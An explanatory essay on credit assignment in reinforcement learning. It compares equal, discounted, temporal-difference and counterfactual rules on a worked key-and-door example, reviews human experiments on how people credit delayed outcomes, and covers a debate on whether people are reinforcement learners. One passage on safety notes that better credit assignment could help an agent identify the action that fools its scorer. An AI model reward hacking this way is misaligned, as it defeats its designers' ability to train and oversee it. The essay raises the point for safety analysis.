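# Should reinforcement learning agents assign credit to past actions as people do?

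## What credit assignment is and what "human-like" could mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. The program is the *agent*, and it interacts with an *environment*, such as a board game or a computer terminal. At each step the agent observes its situation, or *state*, and takes an *action*. The action can change the state, and the environment may send back a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per episode (one complete attempt at the task, also called a rollout).

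Many agents also learn a *value function*, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a state. A chess player one move from delivering checkmate has received no reward yet, but the position's value is high. The first practical pitfall Bista (2026) lists in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is confusing reward with value.

When a reward comes late, it is unclear which of the earlier actions earned it. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called the difficulty of "distributing credit for success of a complex strategy among the many decisions" behind it the credit assignment problem. He had games such as chess and checkers in mind, and chess is still the usual illustration. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), a work on reinforcement learning with several agents, gives a version in which the player receives +1 for a win, −1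 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and nothing before the game ends. If the player wins, the last move did not win the game alone, and some of the earlier moves may have been mistakes.

Minsky considered the obvious remedy of splitting the credit evenly, so that if a win took a million decisions, each could receive a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only when the decisions were largely independent of one another, and he judged machines whose decisions are that independent to be weak problem-solvers.

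### Temporal and structural credit

Credit assignment means deciding how much each past action, or each part of the learner, contributed to an outcome. Temporal credit assignment divides the credit among actions taken at different times, such as moves 12 and 30 of a board game. Structural credit assignment divides it among the things inside the learner that produced an action, such as features of the board, intermediate thoughts or network weights. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, treats these as two subproblems of one problem and distinguishes both from exploration, which is how an agent comes across useful experiences, such as a win, in the first place.

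An early failure shows why structural credit is hard in its own right. Minsky described a machine by the researcher Friedberg that tried to write programs 64 instructions long. Whenever a random program worked, the machine raised the chance of using each of that program's instructions again in the same position. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that a single instruction achieves nothing alone, so credit has to go to groups of instructions that work together.

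The standard way to solve the structural problem in neural networks is backpropagation, which *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) gives as the canonical example. The algorithm works backwards through the network and computes how much a small change in each weight would have changed the error. In a typical agent, a temporal rule sets how strongly to reinforce each action, and backpropagation turns that number into changes to the weights.

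### One episode under four rules

For example, an episode might last four steps and end with a reward of 1. At step 2 the agent picks up a key that it could have left. After step 4 a door opens because the agent has the key. Its actions at steps 1, 3 and 4 make no difference. Four common rules divide the credit as follows.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
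| Discounted credit (factor 0.9) | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| TD learning, values after episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| TD learning, values after episode 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If R is the total reward of the episode and cₜ is the credit of step t, equal credit means cₜ = R for every t. The learning algorithm makes each action more likely in proportion to its credit, so it reinforces the three idle steps as much as picking up the key. Over many episodes this error averages out, because the idle actions occur about as often in failures as in successes, while picking up the key occurs only in successes. The drawback is the number of episodes this takes. Outcome-only training of language models follows the same rule, with one score covering a whole rollout. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, notes that equal credit is exactly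 right for a task in which every action was strictly necessary. In such tasks, though, a single wrong action can bring blame on all the correct ones before it.

Discounting weights credit by closeness in time. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and

cₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.9 and a single reward at step 4, step 1 receives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 and step 4 receives the full 1. The step that mattered gets less than two later steps that did not. (If γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the rule reduces to equal credit.) Pignatelli and colleagues describe this as using time as a proxy for causality, and they report that methods relying on temporal distance alone usually do poorly when effects are delayed. Early training is the worst period. An agent exploring at random may pick up a key, wander about for hundreds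 of steps and only then stumble on the door, and the wandering collects more credit than the key.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the final outcome. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, set it against conventional methods, which learn from the gap between a prediction and what actually happened. TD learning uses the gap between one prediction and the next. Someone forecasting Saturday's weather has a fairly good idea by Friday, and can correct Thursday's forecast without waiting for Saturday. In symbols, with V(s) for the estimated value of state s,

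δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and then V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ.

Here δₜ (delta) is the TD error, and α (alpha) is the step size, the fraction of the error that the agent corrects in each update.

Every value starts at 0, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. In the first episode, steps 1 to 3 each lead from one state with value 0 to another, so their errors are 0. At step 4 the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(s₄) rises to 0.5. In the second episode, step 3 leads to a state with value 0.5. Its error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so V(s₃) rises to 0.225, while V(s₄) rises to 0.75. The effect of the reward moves back one step per episode, so it reaches step 2, the one that mattered, only in the third.

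TD learning is often worse than discounting at the start of training, as it is here, but what happens later depends on whether the agent varies its behaviour. If it always repeats the same four actions, the values settle at 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which is the same as discounted credit. If it instead picks up the key half the time, and γ is 1 to keep the numbers simple, the values settle at 0.5 before the choice, 1 after the agent takes the key and 0 after it leaves the key behind. The TD errors in a successful episode are then 0, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the whole correction falls on step 2. This 0.5 is the *advantage* of picking up the key, which is the reward the agent can expect after the action minus the value of the state in which it acted. This result requires the state to include whether the agent has the key. Otherwise, the agent cannot tell the two situations apart and learns a mixture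 of their values.

An eligibility trace speeds up the slow early phase. The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* describe it as "a short-term, fading memory". The agent keeps a number e(s) for each state. At every step all of these numbers shrink by the factor γλ, and the number for the current state goes up by 1:

eₜ(s) = γλeₜ₋₁(s), plus 1 if s is the current state.

Each TD error then changes every state's value in proportion to its trace, V(s) ← V(s) + αδₜeₜ(s). The setting λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, controls how fast the trace fades. With λ = 0.8, the traces at the end of the first episode are about 0.37, 0.52, 0.72 and 1, so the single TD error of 1 raises all four values at once, to about 0.19, 0.26, 0.36 and 0.5. According to *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020), λ = 0 is the one-step method above, and λ = 1 amounts to learning from the complete return. The trace needs some extra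 memory, one number per state in the simplest version, as *Truncating Temporal Differences* notes. It carries credit back faster, but it fades with time whatever the agent did, so it doesn't show which step deserved the credit.

Counterfactual credit is the difference an action made:

cₜ = R − R′ₜ,

where R′ₜ is the reward the episode would have brought if the agent had acted differently at step t and everything else had stayed the same, apart from the consequences of that change. Without the key the door stays shut, so step 2 gets 1 − 0 = 1. A change at any other step leaves the reward at 1, so those steps get 1 − 1 = 0.

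The credit this formula gives depends on what replaces the agent's action and on how joint causes are handled. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replace the action with one from a baseline policy, which can be random, fixed in advance or the agent's own. If the baseline picks up the key half the time, step 2 gets an average credit of 0.5 instead of 1. If steps 2 and 3 had both been necessary, changing either one would have lost the reward, so each would get a credit of 1, for a total of 2 on a reward of 1. If either step would have been enough, changing just one would have lost nothing, so both would get 0. To handle such cases, Li and colleagues use the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory that averages an action's contribution over every combination of other actions that could be changed with it. In both cases, it gives each step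 half the credit.

The paper's main example separates skill from luck. The agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On one branch the last action determines the reward, and on the other a coin flip does. After a lucky win, discounting gives the last action full credit although it had no effect, whereas the advantage and the counterfactual rule both give it zero. In the paper's own comparison, only the counterfactual rule also credited the first action correctly, giving it more credit when it led to the branch where skill affected the reward.

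But nobody observes R′ₜ, so an agent has to estimate it with a simulator, a learned model of the environment or indirect statistics. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a trade-off. Causal measures of influence are more reliable when the environment changes, but they are hard to learn from experience. Ordinary action values are easier to learn, but they contain little information beyond what the present task requires.

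### Three meanings of "human-like"

Li and colleagues suggest that people find credit assignment easy because they reason counterfactually. Their example is chess masters, who review key positions after a game and work out where other moves would have led. This is an anecdote about unusual people doing deliberate analysis. It also leaves open which of at least three kinds of resemblance between person and machine is meant.

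An agent could resemble people in its *learning behaviour*: after the same actions and the same outcomes, its later choices would shift in the way a person's do, mistakes included. It could resemble them in *mechanism*, which means that the computation inside it matches the one in the brain. Or it could end up with the same *values*, in the everyday sense of what it works to bring about and what it avoids. (A value function is something narrower, an estimate of future reward, and an agent can have an accurate one for a reward that no person cares about.)

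Two learners can behave the same way but use different mechanisms. Suppose one agent uses traces with λ = 1, while another stores the whole episode, waits for the end and then computes the discounted return for each step. With the settings above, both raise the four values by 0.3645, 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5 in the first episode. An observer who saw only these results could not tell which agent kept a running memory and which calculated the returns afterwards. Similarly, a simple formula that fits the choices of human volunteers does not establish how they made those choices.

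Two agents can also share a learning mechanism without sharing values. *Learning and Sequential Decision Making* (Barto, Sutton and Watkins, 1990) treats TD learning both as a model of animal conditioning and as an engineering method. Recordings of dopamine cells in monkeys support the biological model. The cells at first fire when juice arrives, and over training the response moves back to the earliest signal that reliably predicts juice, much as the TD error does. Engineers have also used TD learning to train a program that plays backgammon at expert level. The monkey and the program may well share a learning rule, but they pursue different goals, juice and winning at backgammon. People, too, disagree about a great deal despite having broadly similar brains.

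Finally, agents can share values without learning in the same way. Li and colleagues prove that their redistribution of reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so an agent that assigned very different credit to each step would still aim at the same result if training were perfect. All four rules in the key example can teach an agent to pick up the key. In practice, though, training stops well short of perfection, and where it stops depends on how the agent assigned credit. The optimal policy also leaves some behaviour open. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that when one action settles the outcome, any choice at the other steps is optimal, so an agent can solve the task without knowing which action mattered. Two agents could both open the door every time and still have different habits at steps 1, 3 and 4. Those habits would matter if the environment changed so that one of the actions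 at those steps reduced the reward.

Whether agents should assign credit as people do is therefore several questions. One is whether more human-like credit assignment would improve performance, by letting an agent learn from fewer episodes or handle longer delays between action and outcome. For this question, the human mechanism matters only if it is a good way to achieve those gains. Much of the engineering effort now goes into language models, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) covers 69 papers on credit assignment for them from January 2024 to July 2026.

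A separate question is whether people could predict what an agent will do if it learns from its experiences as they do. Someone who sees a colleague's shortcut go wrong can usually guess what the colleague will do next time. But an agent could match people on the tasks where researchers compared them and still generalise differently elsewhere, so similar behaviour on a few tasks might not make it predictable, and the mechanism it uses to assign credit might also matter.

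The safety form of the question is whether human-like credit assignment would make reward hacking (earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend) more or less likely, and whether it would leave the agent with goals its designers can accept. Better credit assignment is not obviously safer, because an agent that identifies exactly which action raised its score will also identify the action that fooled the scorer. Some alignment researchers therefore want credit assignment to be less human-like in certain respects, so that some outcomes never affect the credit given to particular actions or change particular parts of the learner.

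## How people assign credit for delayed outcomes

When a reward comes late, people seem to use more than one of the credit rules in the key example. They give some credit to whatever they did shortly before the reward, much as an eligibility trace would. They also credit whatever they believe caused the reward, which they may have to work out by reasoning backwards from later evidence. Each process produces its own typical errors.

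### Credit by closeness in time

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the idea that reward strengthens behaviour its classic form, the law of effect. The law, as quoted in Postman's *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect* (1947), holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response if satisfaction accompanies or closely follows it. Critics asked how a reward could act on a response that was already over. Thorndike replied that some physical remnant of the response must still be there when the reward arrives. Nobody could check this at the time, and Postman observed that the two sides had argued mostly on logical grounds. The eligibility trace in reinforcement learning is much the same idea, with a formula for how fast the remnant fades.

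Thorndike also found that reward could strengthen the wrong response. In his experiments on what he called the *spread of effect*, published in 1933, participants answered each word on a list with a number from 1 to 10. The experimenter called the answer to one word "right", whatever the number was, and the answers around it "wrong". Participants later repeated a wrong answer more often the closer it had been to the right one on the list. *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) reports that Thorndike thought this the most significant finding of his career. He saw no logical reason to repeat one wrong answer more than another, so he concluded that the reward had spread automatically.

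According to Hearst, later results support the spread of effect for wrong answers immediately after the right one, but not for those before it. That weakens the case for treating it as early evidence of an eligibility trace, which carries credit back to what came before a reward. The usual explanation today is that people confuse neighbouring positions in the list, so some of the credit for the fifth word goes to the sixth. Thorndike had considered this and believed he could rule it out. If that explanation is right, the spread of effect is a failure of structural credit assignment, because the learner confuses the things that could receive credit.

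In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making*, Lehmann, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested whether a reward immediately reinforces earlier actions as well as the last one, as it would with an eligibility trace. In most tasks, one-step TD learners, which have no trace, behave like learners with one after a few episodes, so the researchers looked at what people did after exactly one reward.

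Participants moved through a small environment of six states, each with its own picture, and pressed one of two buttons in each state until they reached a goal. In the first episode, any three presses led through the same states to the goal. The software then fixed those presses as the correct ones for later episodes. Half of the second episodes took the participant back to the state two moves before the goal. One-step TD learning predicts a 50% chance of the correct press there, because the first reward has changed only the value of the last move. Participants made the correct press 85% of the time.

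Twelve people did this picture version. The researchers also ran versions with sounds (15 people) or screen positions (22 people) instead of pictures, in case participants had been making up a story to link the pictures, and the results were similar. A control group of ten returned to the same state with no reward in between. They repeated their earlier press 56% of the time, which was not reliably different from chance, so the 85% depended on the reward and not just on a tendency to repeat a press. In the main experiment, participants' pupils also widened more when they returned to the state after the reward, and across the task the widening tracked the TD error of a model with a trace.

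Lehmann and colleagues then fitted learning models to all the choices. The best-fitting values of λ, which sets how slowly the trace fades, were 0.81 with pictures, 0.96 with sounds and 0.69 with positions. The trace had a time constant of about 10 seconds, meaning that roughly 37% of it was left after 10 seconds, or two or three decisions. It lasted slightly longer than the traces physiologists have measured at synapses in the striatum, a brain region where dopamine affects learning.

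It is unclear whether the trace fades with time or with the number of decisions a person makes. Tartaglia, Clarke and Herzog (2017), in *What to Choose Next?*, found that it faded with decisions and not with time as such. Lehmann and colleagues could not separate the two because they did not systematically vary the pace of their task. An engineer copying the trace would have to choose between them, since an agent's steps can differ greatly in length.

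The experiment leaves two other things open. A person could produce the same 85% by replaying the whole episode once the reward arrived, and Lehmann and colleagues count such methods as members of the same family. The environment also had no idle steps. Each press that participants had made on the way to the goal became part of a correct route, so it was right to credit all of them. The result doesn't say whether people would also have credited a press that made no difference, as an eligibility trace would. (The next section turns to a navigation task in which researchers compared several credit rules with people's choices.)

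### Credit by cause

People can also redirect credit when they find out later what produced an outcome. In *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment*, Moran, Keramati and colleagues (2019) studied how this affects *model-free* learning, which stores a value for each action and adjusts it according to the reward that followed. This is simpler than *model-based* learning, which uses knowledge of how the environment works to calculate where an action will lead.

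Forty participants each played 504 rounds in an imaginary castle with four objects and four rooms. Each object opened two rooms, and each room either held a treasure worth one point or was empty. For example, the key might open the green and brown rooms, and the stove the green and blue rooms. In most rounds, participants chose between two objects. In every third round, they chose between two pairs of objects, and an invisible ghost used one object from the chosen pair without revealing which. If the pair was the key and the stove, the green room opened first, which didn't identify the object because both opened that room. If the brown room opened next, participants who remembered which rooms each object opened could tell that the ghost had used the key.

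The researchers measured credit by what people chose in the next round. Suppose a participant had found treasure in the brown room and now had to choose between the key and another object that also opened that room. A purely model-based learner would ignore the treasure, because it raises the expected reward of both objects equally. But participants were 15.9 percentage points more likely to choose the key if the brown room had held treasure than if it had been empty. This difference reflects model-free credit given to the object they could infer the ghost had used.

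The inference shifted credit towards the right object, but some credit still went to the stove, which does not open the brown room. When people chose between the stove and another object that didn't open the brown room, treasure in the brown room made them 8.6 points more likely to choose the stove.

Participants also seemed to give the ghost's object extra credit for treasure in the first room, although they could not have known which object was the ghost's when that room opened. This suggests they assigned or revised the credit after seeing the second room. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.048), so it deserves less weight than the others. Models that relied on eligibility traces instead of inference could not reproduce the overall pattern.

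People may differ widely in ways the averages don't show. For the group, Moran and colleagues could easily reject a model that gives both objects equal credit, but they could reject it for only 12 of the 40 participants individually. They had not designed the task to detect effects in individuals, but some participants may never have made the inference, and others may have made it only some of the time.

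One follow-up, *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference* (Deserno, Moran and colleagues, 2021), links the process to dopamine, the chemical messenger usually associated with the TD error. Another, *Efficiency and prioritization of inference-based credit assignment*, reports that when people had to infer a hidden outcome, they learned less from the outcome they could see. A third, *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, comes closest to the counterfactual rule. Its experiments suggest that after an outcome people may work out what they ought to have done and revise the value of their earlier options. This is better evidence than the anecdote about chess masters, though the revision appeared in participants' ratings of the options and not in their choices.

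In the castle, people had to decide which of two objects deserved credit, but sometimes none of a person's options does. Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues (2019) argue in *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* that a rational person should learn less from an outcome that a hidden cause probably produced. They tested this with a gold-mining game, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*. Participants repeatedly chose between a yellow mine and a green one and received either gold or rocks. Hidden agents could interfere with the result, and the researchers varied whether the interference produced good or bad outcomes.

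Suppose a mine yields gold 60% of the time and rocks otherwise, but a thief swaps whatever comes out for rocks in 30% of rounds. The chance of getting rocks is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the thief is responsible for 0.3/0.58, or about 52%, of those cases. A miner who finds rocks should therefore give them only about half as much weight as evidence about the mine as they would have without the thief. The thief never leaves gold, so gold should count in full. If a benefactor left gold instead, the miner should give gold less weight and count rocks in full.

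In the two experiments in *Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes*, with 80 and 255 participants, people learned more from successes than from failures, or the reverse, depending on which kind of hidden agent was influencing the outcomes. So a person who learns more from successes may correctly believe that something else caused the failures, and isn't necessarily vain or optimistic. If that belief is false, though, they will learn too little from their own mistakes.

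A causal belief also changes what people learn only if they use it. In *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*, children attributed outcomes to hidden agents more often than adolescents and adults did, but they may have relied less on those attributions when updating the value of their own actions. The researchers suggest that the children were less sure of their judgements. A brain-imaging follow-up by Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues, *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning*, links attribution to the circuits between the cortex and the striatum involved in learning from reward.

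### How credit spreads to irrelevant options

In the castle experiment, people gave some credit to an object the ghost had not used. Lamba, Nassar and FeldmanHall, in *Prefrontal cortex state representations shape human credit assignment*, measured how much credit people misassign, how much they differ in this, and what their brains are doing at the time. They recruited 30 adults aged 21 to 36 and excluded two who had moved too much in the scanner, leaving 28.

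Each participant played two games with identical payoffs. In one, they decided how much of $10 to invest with each of four people, whose faces they saw. In the other, they invested in four slot machines of different colours. The experimenters quadrupled the investment, and the partner or machine returned between nothing and half of the total, so participants could at most double what they invested. In each game, one partner or machine always returned more than the participant had invested, one always returned less, one returned about the same and one was erratic. Each game had 60 rounds, 15 with each partner or machine, in mixed order. The best strategy was to invest everything with the option that always returned more and nothing with the one that always returned less.

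Participants came closer to that strategy with people. They invested an average of $7.12 with the generous partner and $1.71 with the stingy one, compared with $6.43 and $2.71 in the corresponding machines. The difference appears to come from how they assigned credit. With machines, a good result on the previous round raised investment in the next machine and a bad one lowered it, even though one machine's payout should have no bearing on how much to invest in a different one. With human partners, the relation was reversed.

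The researchers captured this with a small change to an ordinary learning rule. As before, α is the step size, or learning rate; the error δ is here just the reward minus the value of the chosen option j. A parameter CA, for credit assignment, divides the update between option j and the others:

Vⱼ ← Vⱼ + αδ × CA

Vₖ ← Vₖ + αδ × (1 − CA)/n, for each other option k,

where n is the number of other options, here three. If CA is 1, all the credit goes where it belongs. If CA is 0.25, all four values move by the same amount and the learner in effect treats the options as one.

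The average CA was 0.74 for people and 0.54 for slot machines. In a disappointing round with δ = −10 and α = 0.5, a CA of 0.74 lowers the value of the chosen option by 3.70 and each of the other three by 0.43. A CA of 0.54 lowers the chosen option by only 2.70 and each of the others by 0.77. A bad outcome from one machine therefore also lowers the values of three machines that didn't cause it, and over many rounds the learner finds it harder to tell good options from bad.

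This model fitted the choices better than one in which people simply forgot what they had learned. The best version had separate CA values for good and bad surprises, because participants assigned credit for gains more precisely and spread blame for losses to other partners or machines. When a partner or machine came up again, its past gains affected the investment more than its past losses did. Losses from the round just before, with a different partner or machine, affected the investment more than gains from that round did. Lamba and colleagues relate this to experiments in which people who have learned to fear one signal come to fear similar ones. Spreading blame can be sensible where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, but it misleads a person whose options are unrelated. Lamba and colleagues suggest it may play a part in anxiety disorders.

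Thorndike had also noticed that good and bad outcomes affect learning differently. In his word experiments, being told "right" made people repeat an answer, while being told "wrong" did little to discourage them from repeating it. But Hearst points out that the comparison was hardly fair, because "right" identifies the correct answer and "wrong" rules out only one of many.

In brain scans, the researchers found activity patterns that were distinct for each partner or machine and stayed the same from round to round. These patterns were in the medial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. People with clearer patterns at the moment of choice had higher CA values and earned more money. CA was also higher in people whose pattern for a partner or machine at feedback resembled their pattern the next time they made a choice involving it. This suggests that the brain needs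 to keep track of which option led to an outcome until that option comes up again. Neither differences in learning rate nor differences in how strongly the brain responded to surprise explained the results. The responses to surprise were about equally strong in the two games.

This small correlational study can't show on its own that clear patterns cause precise credit assignment. Lamba and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with damage to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex were more likely to credit irrelevant causes, which makes a causal role more plausible. Faces are also richer and more memorable than coloured machines, which weakens the comparison between the two games. The researchers respond that people still learned faster about partners in an earlier experiment with equally complex images. For engineering, the variation between participants may be the more useful result,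 because a designer who wants "human-like" precision would have to decide whose to copy and in which setting.

### Is human agency reinforcement learning?

All these researchers describe their participants with reinforcement learning models. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, defends the larger claim that people *are* reinforcement learning agents. The case Sripada summarises in a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, rests mainly on how many kinds of behaviour and thought these models cover. Cognitive scientists have used learned values to model choices about money, other people and morality, and have applied related models to sequences of movements, attention, what people hold in working memory and deliberation itself. If one architecture accounts for so much, it is a serious candidate for how human agency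 works in general.

People care about things that evolution could not have specified, such as a particular football team. Sripada addresses this difficulty with a process he calls attachment. A child enjoys the company of a parent and friends and likes watching displays of athletic skill. These innate rewards attach to the Detroit Lions, and from then on the team's fortunes also produce reward signals. The innate basis stays fixed. Learning can change which actions a person values, but on Sripada's account it can't revise the reward function, because that function defines success for the learning process.

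Sripada concludes from this that an agent with a bad reward function will always choose what that function favours if its values are accurate and it makes no mistakes. It could do good only by accident or through ignorance, and no amount of learning would give it better aims. He infers that reinforcement learning agents, human or artificial, can't be truly morally responsible for what they do. Whether people are such agents is, he says, an open empirical question.

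Much of the opposition concerns whether the brain compares options in a common currency of value. Sripada argues that it does in *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* (2026), against critics who say that some routes to action bypass value and that different psychological systems share no such currency. The activity of many neurons changes with an option's estimated value to a person, and researchers have often concluded that those neurons encode value. The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv, who oppose Sripada's view, consider the alternative that the brain does not represent value in this sense at all. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) also questions the assumption that people put all their options on one scale.

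Even if these critics are right, people could still be reinforcement learners, because some reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy directly and store no values. Lehmann and colleagues fitted one such method, Reinforce, to their participants' choices, and it did about as well as the value-based models with a trace. The choices in that experiment therefore don't show whether people store values.

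Other critics ask where an animal's reward comes from, since nobody writes its reward function as engineers do for an artificial agent. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this an open challenge for reinforcement learning as a model of animal behaviour, as is the way the value of the same thing changes with context. They discuss theories in which animals keep track of their current and desired internal states. The philosopher de Font Reaulx accepts much of Sripada's picture but treats reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity that the agent actually seeks. If so, an agent could have reason to doubt a reward signal, whereas the standard algorithms always take it as given.

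Another objection concerns planning. In the tradition of the philosopher Michael Bratman, people form intentions that persist and guide later choices, but intentions explain little in Sripada's theory. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that a standing intention removes options before the person has computed their value. Someone committed to one career may never consider a job in another, even one they would value highly. A mechanism that filtered options only by value could not explain this, because it would let the highly valued job through. The abstract proposes a hybrid in which commitments filter the options, while memory processes, such as replaying past experiences, gradually change how attractive a commitment feels. The argument is philosophical, and the abstract reports no new experiment.

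The planning objection seems the hardest to answer with the evidence on credit assignment. Lehmann's participants worked against a 12-minute limit, Lamba's played 60 rounds of each game, and all of them had a few options and a clear score. The experiments show that reward changes people's later choices in ways that reinforcement learning models can describe, provided the models include features such as traces, causal inference and imperfect credit. That is evidence against AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's blanket claim that people do not use reinforcement learning (discussed later with outcome-only training). But the experiments fall well short of showing that the same is true of choices in a career or a friendship.

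### Features an engineer might copy

An engineer can borrow a feature of human credit assignment without settling that dispute. The list below labels each feature a strength or an error, depending on whether it assigns credit to the actions that caused the outcome.

| Human feature | Strength or error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting several earlier actions after a single reward | Strength for speed; an error if some of the actions were idle | Lehmann and colleagues |
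| Redirecting credit when later information identifies the cause | Strength | Moran and colleagues |
| Learning less from outcomes with an outside cause | Strength if the causal belief is true; otherwise an excuse for ignoring mistakes | Dorfman and colleagues |
| Working out afterwards what one should have done | Strength, though the evidence comes from ratings and not choices | *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* |
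| Keeping a distinct record of each option from feedback to the next choice | Strength | Lamba and colleagues |
| Leaving some credit with an option that later evidence rules out | Error | Moran and colleagues |
| Letting losses spread to unrelated options | Error, except where dangers tend to come in groups | Lamba and colleagues |
| Repeating a wrong answer because it came just after a right one | Error | Hearst |

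## Three credit rules compared with people in one navigation task

The experiments described so far fitted learning models to people's choices. Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (*Credit Assignment*, 2023) instead ran agents with different credit rules on a task that 400 people had played, and compared how people and agents learned. They concluded that an agent giving equal credit to every step resembles people best. Their data support this for the early episodes, but on most other measures the TD agents resemble people more closely.

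### Learning from stored instances

Most of the agents used instance-based learning (IBL), Gonzalez and two colleagues' 2003 theory of how people decide from experience. An IBL agent stores experiences as *instances*, each recording a situation, an action and an outcome. It judges an action by recalling how earlier attempts turned out.

An instance's activation measures how readily the agent can recall it. In the version used here, activation depends on how recently and how often the agent has had that experience:

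A = ln Σ(t − t′)⁻ᵈ + noise,

where t is the current time, the sum runs over the times t′ at which the agent had the experience, and d sets how fast memories decay. The agent turns activations into retrieval probabilities and uses them to average the remembered outcomes x, a step the theory calls *blending*:

pᵢ = exp(Aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Aⱼ/τ), and V = Σpᵢxᵢ.

Here τ (tau) rises with the amount of noise. The agent picks the action with the highest blended value V.

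For example, suppose an agent has turned right at a cell twice, with an outcome of 0.9 four steps ago and 0.1 sixteen steps ago. With the default settings, and ignoring noise, the retrieval probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The blended value is 0.80, above the plain average of 0.5, because the good outcome is more recent.

The credit rule determines which outcome goes into each instance. The equal-credit agent stores the value of the target it reached as the outcome of every action in the episode. The exponential agent reduces that value by 1% for each step before the end. After every move, the third variant, IBL-TD, stores the current blended value plus a fraction of the TD error. The researchers also ran Q-learning, a standard TD algorithm that keeps one number for each action in each state and does not store separate experiences.

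The exponential rule barely differs from equal credit in this task. No episode lasted more than 31 steps, so even the first action received at least 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of the target's value. The study therefore mainly compares credit from the final outcome with one-step TD learning.

### The grid and the players

Players moved up, down, left or right through an 11×11 grid containing a few obstacles and four coloured targets of different values. They lost 1 point for each move and 5 for each collision, and could gain up to 100 for reaching a target. An episode ended when the player reached a target or after 31 steps, and every player had 40 episodes in the same grid, starting from the same cell. The best target was always farther from the start than the nearest lesser target, but its higher value outweighed the points lost on the extra moves. It was one move farther in *simple* grids and four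 moves farther in *complex* grids, which also had an obstacle in the direct path to it.

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 305 people online for the first experiment and 301 for the second, and report results for 206 and 194 of them. The others played a mixture of simple and complex grids, a condition the researchers omitted because they found nothing notable in it.

In the first experiment, participants saw the outline of the grid and their own position, and each move revealed what the new cell contained. The second experiment showed one cell at a time, with its coordinates, the number of steps taken and the last cost or reward. The aim was to give people no more information than the agents had. But the instructions still described a grid with obstacles and coloured targets worth 0 to 100 points, and the agents had no such description at the start.

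The two main measures were PMax, the proportion of episodes in which a player reached the best target, and POptimal, the proportion in which the player reached it by a shortest route. The researchers ran each agent three times in each of 126 grids and used the same runs for both experiments.

| | PMax, simple | PMax, complex | POptimal, simple | POptimal, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, grid shown (experiment 1) | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
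| People, grid hidden (experiment 2) | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Equal credit | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Exponential credit | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| IBL-TD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Q-learning | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

### Does equal credit fit people best?

On average PMax, both TD agents were closer to people than the equal-credit agent in all four conditions. The equal-credit agent did especially badly at finding shortest routes in simple grids. It found them in 14% of episodes, compared with 66% for people who could see the grid and 49% for IBL-TD. Across both measures, it was closer to people than the TD agents in only one of eight comparisons, the one for shortest routes in hidden complex grids, where no agent was close to people.

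The evidence for equal credit therefore comes from the learning curves. In simple grids, the PMax of the equal-credit agents rose over the episodes much as people's did. The TD agents began far below people and then improved steeply. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people new to a task may wait for the outcome and then credit every step equally, because they can't yet tell which steps mattered.

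They also argue that complexity affects people and the outcome-based agents but not the TD agents. Their supplementary statistics contradict this. Both TD agents reached the best target significantly less often in complex grids (p = 0.009 for IBL-TD and 0.017 for Q-learning), while the effect on the equal-credit agent was not quite significant (p = 0.056). All the agents were much less sensitive to complexity than people were.

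The 2024 symposium version of *Credit Assignment* draws a more cautious conclusion. According to its abstract, no mechanism fully explains how people learned, though the main text still ranks equal credit as the closest match.

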